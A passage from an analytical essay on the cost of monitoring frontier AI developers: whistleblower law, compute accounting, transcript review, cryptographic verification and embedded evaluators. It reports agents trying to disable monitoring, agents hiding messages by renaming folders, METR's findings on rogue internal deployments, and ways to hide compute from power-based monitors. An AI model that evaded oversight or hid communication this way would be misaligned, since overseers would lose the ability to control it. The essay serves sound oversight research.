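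The cap is less restrictive than the table suggests if one course of conduct counts as many violations. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty per violation but has no rule for counting violations. If a court treated twenty skipped tests as twenty violations, the total could reach $20 million. A company that is caught may also lose customers or face lawsuits, and those losses belong in *F* too. But the regulator does not control them, and they are likely to be small if few people hear about the violation.

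When fines are capped, a regulator may deter more violations by concentrating its inspections. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this idea, from a 2004 paper by Lando and Shavell, with the example of auditing only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. Suppose a smaller violation would save each of the ten developers $500,000. With a $1 million cap, a company complies only if it faces at least a 50% chance of detection. If the regulator has the budget for two inspections and spreads them randomly across all ten, each faces a 20% chance and none is deterred. If it announces that both inspections will fall within a named group of four, those four face a 50% chance and comply. The other six know they won't be inspected, so the regulator should choose the four with the most dangerous models.

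Very high fines have drawbacks even where the law allows them. According to Polinsky and Shavell, juries may become less willing to convict, and offenders may work harder to avoid detection, so raising *F* can lower *p*. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity. The studies he cites covered seven serious crimes by individuals, so they are weak evidence about AI companies. If the same holds for companies, a regulator that halves its inspections would need to more than double its fines to maintain deterrence.

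The theory supports punishing missing tests and reports before anyone is hurt. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the right fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm is $1 billion and the chance of detection is one in ten, the fine is $10 billion, which some developers could not pay. A company that causes a catastrophe may also have no assets left to pay a fine. The gain from skipping a test is far smaller than the harm from a disaster, so a fine for skipping the test can realistically exceed the gain.

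### What random checks can find

Spot checks reduce the cost of an inspection once the regulator has access to the developer. For example, a developer might promise that an employee will review every alert from its system monitoring within a day, and keep a record of each alert. An inspector can then take a random sample of these records and check whether the reviews took place.

Let *q* be the share of records in violation. The chance that one random record is clean is 1 − *q*. The chance that all *n* records in the sample are clean is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

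**1 − (1 − q)^n**

If staff ignored 1% of the alerts, 300 random checks would find at least one such case about 95% of the time. The chance is about the same for a million records or a billion, and slightly higher for a very small archive, because the inspector does not draw the same record twice. At an hour per record, one person could finish the checks in about eight weeks.

| Share of records in violation | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
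|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

The last row matters most for catastrophic risk. A developer may handle a million alerts properly and ignore the one that showed an agent escaping. Three hundred random checks would almost certainly miss it. Random sampling is good at catching habits, such as a team regularly skipping reviews, but very poor at catching single events. It also does little to deter the company from hiding that one alert, because with a 0.03% chance of detection and a penalty capped at $1 million, the expected penalty is $300.

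The formula also holds only if the archive is complete and the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of the bad records sampled, the chance of finding one at a 1% violation rate falls from 95% to about 78%. Sampling cannot find records that the company has deleted.

In a spot check, the regulator pays for the reviewer's time, and the company pays to keep the records and produce them on request. SB 53 does not set up spot checks, and it gives no agency a routine right to inspect even the unredacted documents that developers must keep.

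### Informants and the protection they need

An engineer who saw a manager dismiss the one alert that mattered can tell the state where to look, so the state needs to examine one record instead of a million. The state pays for a hotline and a few investigators, and the company pays for an internal reporting channel. The engineer takes the largest personal risk, because she may lose her job and other companies in a small industry may not hire her.

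Some of these costs are financial. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their shares in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. A government could offset such losses by rewarding informants. Polinsky and Shavell warn that open rewards can lead too many people to hunt for the same violators, although this seems less of a problem when only insiders have the information. SB 53 offers no reward, but a court can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a retaliation case.

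LawAI explains that California's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or to a responsible person in the company. Only "covered employees", whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Suppose a company follows its safety framework exactly, but the framework does not cover one way a model could escape. A member of the safety team could report this with protection, but an engineer on another team might not be protected.

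California's whistleblower law does not make clear which employees it protects. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. The law excludes the staff of outside evaluation firms. It also excludes contractors, even though companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. It does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, though an employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to block a dismissal.

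*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that earlier drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to employees in safety roles. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. A spokesman for Senator Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but did not say who had asked for which change (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, San Francisco Public Press).

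Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that companies feared for their trade secrets, and that if too many people were protected, some would use the protections unfairly. This is a real problem, but the bill could have dealt with it by limiting whom informants may tell, since a contractor who reports to the attorney general does not make anything public.

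LawAI reads SB 53 as protecting reports made before harm occurs, and the text supports that reading. Winshell's investigation, which compares the AI law with whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, goes too far in concluding the opposite. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that list helps to define which employees are covered. Those employees may report a "specific and substantial danger", which need not have hurt anyone yet.

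An employee must still have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets SB 53's high threshold for catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". LawAI also worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting, and notes that New York's existing law covers significant harm to even one person. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

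### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, while they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not link the dismissals to that work.

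Two of the three make that connection, or one close to it. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian-language report based on Associated Press coverage, adds that, according to the researchers, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

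OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's full statement, in which OpenAI refers to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promises to bring in outside assessors. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the researchers feared the dismissals had damaged a culture of open disagreement about safety. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model.

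Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who shares security details without permission, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to remove a critic.

SB 53 would only partly help the researchers. It protects covered employees who report to certain people or bodies, but METR is not one of them, so the law would not protect someone merely for giving METR confidential material. Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI might qualify if he told a responsible superior and had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and catastrophic. If he could show in court that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.

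Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining employees know that colleagues lost their jobs after working closely with evaluators, but not which rule those colleagues broke. Cautious employees will probably tell evaluators less. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and requiring them to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies would probably object because more outsiders would see those secrets.

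## How compute records and automated review keep monitoring cheap

Even if a company pressures its engineers to stay quiet, it cannot easily hide that it ran tens of thousands of chips for three months, because chip sellers, electricity suppliers and any cloud provider it used have records of what they sold. Regulators can compare these records with what the developer reports about its training. AI tools can help choose which of the developer's test logs and agent transcripts people should read. Cryptographic methods may eventually let outsiders check some claims without seeing a company's secrets.

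### Estimating training compute

A developer chooses the size of a model and the amount of training text before training begins, so it can estimate the compute in advance. The usual approximation is:

**C = 6ND**

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model trains on. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models *N* counts only the parameters used.

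Training a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40% of that speed. Training the same model would then take 40,000 chips about 87 days. If the cloud provider billed for that much chip time but the developer reported only 5 × 10^25 operations, the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

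The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in its guidelines for general-purpose AI. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations and keep records of how it made the estimate. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. This is precise enough for a model far from the threshold, but a 30% margin around the example model's 1.2 × 10^26 operations runs from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. An estimate that met the EU standard therefore could not show whether California's law covered that model.

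Compute is cheap to monitor mainly because the records already exist. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers log the types of chips a customer uses, the hours, the power draw and the network traffic for their own commercial reasons. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply to each customer. They rate the idea as new and of medium effectiveness.

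When a developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud provider to contradict its claims about how it uses its computing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a company that claims to use 80% of its computing to serve customers and 20% for training, but is actually using the whole site for one large training run. Chip purchases and electricity bills would show how much computing the company could have done, but not whether it was for training or for serving customers.

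### What to count

The formula applies to one training run, but a finished model usually depends on several runs and other work. The next table shows a hypothetical developer that a threshold of 10^26 may or may not cover, depending on which work the regulator counts.

| Work included | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run, by the formula | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
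| Training data written by another model | 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Trial versions the developer discarded | 3 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The EU's count includes fine-tuning and machine-written training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving out repeated calculations and discarded versions, which would keep this developer below the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that this creates a loophole, and they would count everything in the table. Repeated calculations alone can add substantially to the count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run claimed to use 10^25 operations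 in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million in direct development. They say this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train it. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could do the same with compute by moving as much work as possible into activities that don't count toward a threshold. Toner and Fist warned of this in 2023, when compute thresholds were still mostly a proposal. They compared it to splitting large bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

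Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions. First, a developer would not have to count models and datasets that others have released for free, because tracing their origins is often impossible and anyone could have used them. It would still have to count anything it had released itself in roughly the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. Second, a developer would not have to count work done only to reduce risks to society, since companies should not have to skip safety tests to stay below a threshold. Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption, which an auditor could compare with the bills.

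### Why compute is a weaker sign of capability

Even with a perfect count of compute, a regulator could infer less about what a model can do than it could have a few years ago. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire many of the stronger model's abilities with much less compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that, for models of up to 14 billion parameters, distillation typically works better than reinforcement learning and costs substantially less. The comparison may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger, but it suggests that a small developer with access to a strong model's outputs could build a fairly capable model without approaching a legal compute threshold.

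The formula can miss much of the computing used in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and the developer adjusts the model to reinforce whatever led to success. Most of the computing may go into generating the attempts, which the formula leaves out if *D* includes only the tokens used to adjust the model. To an outsider, generating attempts also looks much like serving customers.

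A count of training compute also misses the compute a model uses while it answers, which was the source of much of the progress in the months after SB 1047's veto. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold laws and finds that none imposes a duty based on this compute. It still recommends training compute as a first screen for models that might be highly capable. However, a small training run is no longer a good reason to ignore a developer.

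### Checking the claim against physical evidence

Several research groups are working on ways to check compute claims when the operator may be cheating, mostly for international agreements. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe "compute accounting", in which an inspector estimates a data centre's total computation and checks whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of it. If they do, too little was left for a secret training run.

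At a large site, however, even a small unexplained share is a lot of computing. A data centre with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the operator could explain 90% of those operations, the other 10% would be enough to train the model in the example from scratch.

An inspector also needs to know the total amount of computation, and a power meter gives only a rough idea of it. A chip uses less energy to multiply zeros than ordinary numbers, and less for low-precision arithmetic than for high-precision arithmetic. A company can do its declared work in the way that uses the least energy, let the inspector assume that it used more, and use the difference for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chip. In the worst case, the meter readings could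 not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could do at the declared precision in the same period. When they tried to hide work this way themselves, they hid 0.41 times that maximum.

The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can re-run the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet observe independently. This figure also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two language-model workloads and that the chip was never cold. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole site, but if 0.059 held for the 100,000 chips, it would still allow about 1.9 × 10^26 hidden operations a year, well above California's threshold.

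Power readings are more useful for identifying what kind of work a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that looks for this rhythm. In simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An innocent site would still trigger about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods.

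Watching for a whole day works better. The software caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise the researchers found, which was to vary the amount of work in each step, and it raised a false alarm for only 0.1% of runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. These results are promising for a cheap meter, but no one has yet repeated them at a real data centre, and other work with a similar pattern would also set off the alarm.

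Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor on a real chip. The monitor records the chip's electric current during permitted work, then raises an alarm whenever the current later looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the operator controls the chip during the initial calibration recording. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of calibration data, the monitor missed one form of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

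A state regulator probably does not need such instruments for a company that rents its chips, because the company would need the cloud provider's help to falsify the bill. They matter more for companies that own their data centres and for agreements between countries.

### Automating the developer's paperwork

In their LawAI working paper *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will make regulation cheaper to obey. AI agents could test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, and compile and file transparency reports. If they can do this well, estimates of a law's compliance costs based on today's salaries will be too high. Some burdens would remain, such as a legally required six-month wait before releasing a model's weights, which better software cannot shorten.

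One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the compliance work. An example is a bill against the unauthorised export of the weights of models that would greatly help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify the models the law covered, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% each, for no more than $10,000 per model. The tool would also have to be available to every company on fair terms and produce a summary that people could check.

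This approach would ensure that a small company never faces a bill it cannot pay. But, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, dangerous models may arrive before the tool does, and the law would not be in force when the public needed it. The tool's error rates are also hard to establish. By the formula for random checks, the Secretary would have to test the tool on about 300 models already known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one, to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of them. Probably fewer than 300 such models exist. The companies best able to build the tool may also be the ones the law would regulate, which gives them a reason not to hurry.

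Automating only the developer's side could make monitoring harder. Suppose a company's quarterly report grows from 100 pages to 5,000 because software writes it at almost no cost. At two minutes a page, an official would need about 167 hours to read it, up from about three. The agency would have to skim the report or ignore most of it, although the company had disclosed more than ever.

O'Keefe and Frazier therefore want regulators to automate as well. Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for the US bureau that enforces export controls, which has a small budget and outdated technology. Companies would upload their documents to a platform, and language models would review them. An agency that did this would have to choose its model carefully, because a developer could otherwise end up supplying both the report and the model that reviews it.

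O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest inspecting companies less often if they use approved compliance software. They would deny this benefit to a company that gave the software incomplete information. But inspections are one of the main ways to discover such omissions, so the regulator would still need to randomly inspect some companies in the scheme.

### Reading a million transcripts

AI review tools can save the most labour when nearly all the material is harmless. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts of its agents' work, and ten of them show something serious, such as an agent trying to disable its monitoring. An AI tool flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless transcripts. People then have to read about 1,009 transcripts. At ten minutes each, that takes about 168 hours, or a little over four weeks of full-time work for one person. Reading all one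 million would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years.

More than 99% of the flagged transcripts are false alarms, even though the tool is wrong about only one innocent transcript in a thousand, because there are so many innocent ones. The amount of reading therefore depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

| Innocent transcripts wrongly flagged | Transcripts to read | Hours at ten minutes each |
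|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 10,009 | 1,668 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,009 | 168 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 109 | 18 |

In each case, the human reviewers see nine of the ten serious transcripts. If they instead read 1,009 transcripts chosen at random, they would have about a 1% chance of seeing a serious one.

The method's weakness is that the tool misses one of the ten serious transcripts. A random check of the nearly 999,000 transcripts it passed as harmless would almost certainly miss that one too. The regulator would not know that the tool finds nine cases in ten, because it does not know how many there are. It could estimate the rate by planting transcripts of known misconduct and counting how many the tool flags, though planted cases might be easier to spot than real ones. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and if they recognise only half the serious cases among the more than a thousand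 flagged transcripts, they will report four or five of the ten.

*A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, a 2026 forum post, describes a large business whose staff would read the suspicious parts of everything a frontier model writes during reinforcement learning. It estimates that $5 million a month could pay for 1,000 reviewers, who would catch about 15 serious incidents a month. None of these figures comes from a trial.

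The author assumes 10^13 tokens a month, a tool that flags one in a thousand, and people who each read a million tokens a month. That leaves 10^10 tokens to read, which would take 10,000 people. The figure of 1,000 people is right only if the tenfold speed-up that the author expects from reading software comes on top of the million tokens. Otherwise, at the same pay, the cost is $50 million a month. The estimate of 15 incidents assumes that one transcript in ten million shows a real incident, which nobody outside the companies can check, and that people catch 15% of these incidents.

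Commenters on the post worried that hired readers would leak details of how companies train their models. The author proposes removing sensitive passages and giving each reader only a fragment. This might protect the company, but it would also remove context that readers need to recognise misconduct. One commenter pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had exchanged messages by renaming folders, and doubted that anyone would have known to look for that. A further objection was that developers would end up selecting models that misbehave less visibly. Another commenter replied that this is true of any monitoring, including companies' own.

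### Testing a claim without seeing the secret

Companies would have less reason to fear leaks if outsiders could check a claim without reading the underlying material. The simplest tool for this is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A developer could give a regulator the fingerprint of a test log on the day of the test. If an auditor examined the log a year later, a matching fingerprint would show that the company had not altered it since.

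*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains how a company can return a model's answer with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the model computed the answer correctly, without revealing the model's parameters. The auditor checks the proof instead of repeating the calculation.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) tested a method in which an auditor asks about a single prediction and the company produces a proof that its model made it. The tests used small models that make predictions from tables of data. Producing a proof took less than a second, and checking one took 135 to 327 milliseconds. The auditor does not have to trust the chip maker and can check the same proof again months later. For routine monitoring, a company could produce full proofs for only a fraction of predictions and record fingerprints of the rest for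 spot checks.

The method is far from working on frontier models. *Beyond Training* concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still need research and take too much computation at the scale of the model in the compute example, which uses 500 billion parameters for every token. A "hollow" model, whose parameters require almost no real computation, can also pass such proofs using little compute, according to 2026 research that Kimpson and colleagues cite in their study of covert compute.

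Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into, may be more practical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the developer records fingerprints during fine-tuning. The enclave later loads a saved state of the model, checks it against the fingerprints, repeats a short stretch of the training and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. It then reports a pass or a fail. The outsider learns whether the training happened as recorded, but has to trust the company that made the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to remove the need for that trust with a device that fingerprints all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that an inspector can later match it to the declared work. The device is so far only a schematic design.

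Regulators could use plain fingerprints now. If a developer registered one for the model it tested and another for the model it released, anyone could compare the fingerprints to see whether the models were the same. This would answer one question an auditor might ask about a weapons test, without revealing the model. The auditor would still have to read the test to judge whether it was any good.

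## The case for auditors and evaluators inside the company

Supporters of audits and embedded evaluation think that the person who judges a developer's tests should not work for the developer. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company, with ongoing access to its systems, documents and staff. Supporters argue that companies' reports deserve trust only if outsiders check them, and that a few people with deep access cost little compared with a frontier developer's budget.

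Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that publishing more would be enough. Companies have good reasons to keep many details of their safety and security work confidential, and it takes an expert to interpret them. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading a company's confidential accounts and publishing an opinion on them. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors. All three organisations now have agreements to evaluate frontier developers from the inside, so they have an interest in the paper's conclusion.

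The claim about cost holds up for a small team. METR, a nonprofit, estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main workstreams, including a new one on regular risk assessment of the AI industry, could use about $5 million in 2026. That is 0.5% of the $1 billion in yearly research spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would start to regulate a developer. The estimate excludes what the companies spend on computing, secure workspace and staff who answer questions.

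A larger programme would cost far more. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Together, that averages at least $400 million a year.

### What an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors depend heavily on what the company provides at low levels, but take less on trust and examine more of the company at higher ones.

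| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
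| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across systems and internal processes | Company-wide risks with more confidence, but serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that does not depend on the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the model and read the company's results, but would largely trust that the company supplied the right version. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview the staff who ran the tests and read the records of the decision to release. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out a hidden, stronger model, which would probably require compute checks that researchers are still developing.

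Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can do harm even if it never leaves the company. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since developers keep changing their models. They would therefore attach explicit conditions to each finding. If an auditor judged a model safe on the assumption that a certain filter was running, the finding would lapse when the company switched the filter off.

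### What four companies showed METR

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot of this kind of assessment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on which confidential facts could be made public, and then wrote a joint report on all four.

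METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

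Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from system cards alone, because it depended on unreleased models and on how companies used them internally. Unlike some of METR's earlier agreements, the pilot gave companies no right to approve the final report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR openly describes the concessions it made to the companies. Any of them could have left the pilot without public disclosure before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither central nor fully defensible. It also tried not to invite comparisons between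 companies, so customers and regulators cannot learn from the report which of the four has the weakest controls.

METR says it relies on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot as well as smaller decisions. An evaluator that needs a company's invitation to get access has a reason to avoid offending it. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for disclosure in future assessments.

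### How Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

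CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. The top tier, which only METR has so far, adds access similar to an employee's.

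OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a further test of OpenAI's system monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug and monitor training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some.

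Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of each group's agreement with OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of what OpenAI may withhold from Apollo. The table compares these agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
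|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether their reasoning would give them away | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed code, data, training results and model versions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and transcripts |
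| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any request for more |
| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only employees OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others | The published terms include no right to interview staff |
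| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with independent conclusions | Transluce controls the text but may publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors will see results on internal models that the public will not see.

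In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that, which is persuasive because Transluce takes part in the programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, and credits OpenAI with acting without being forced to. But he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise, and notes that OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

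Critics object most to the limits on assessors' communication with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, so few employees are likely to volunteer information on those terms.

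Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team ignored an alert. Apollo could publish this if it found the alert in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also protects the company when an employee's account is the only evidence.

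OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR, in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising assessors evidence and context to help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated." Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. If OpenAI agrees to that, the first phase will look more like a cautious start than a retreat, but the two sides have not settled the details.

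### What METR could tell the public

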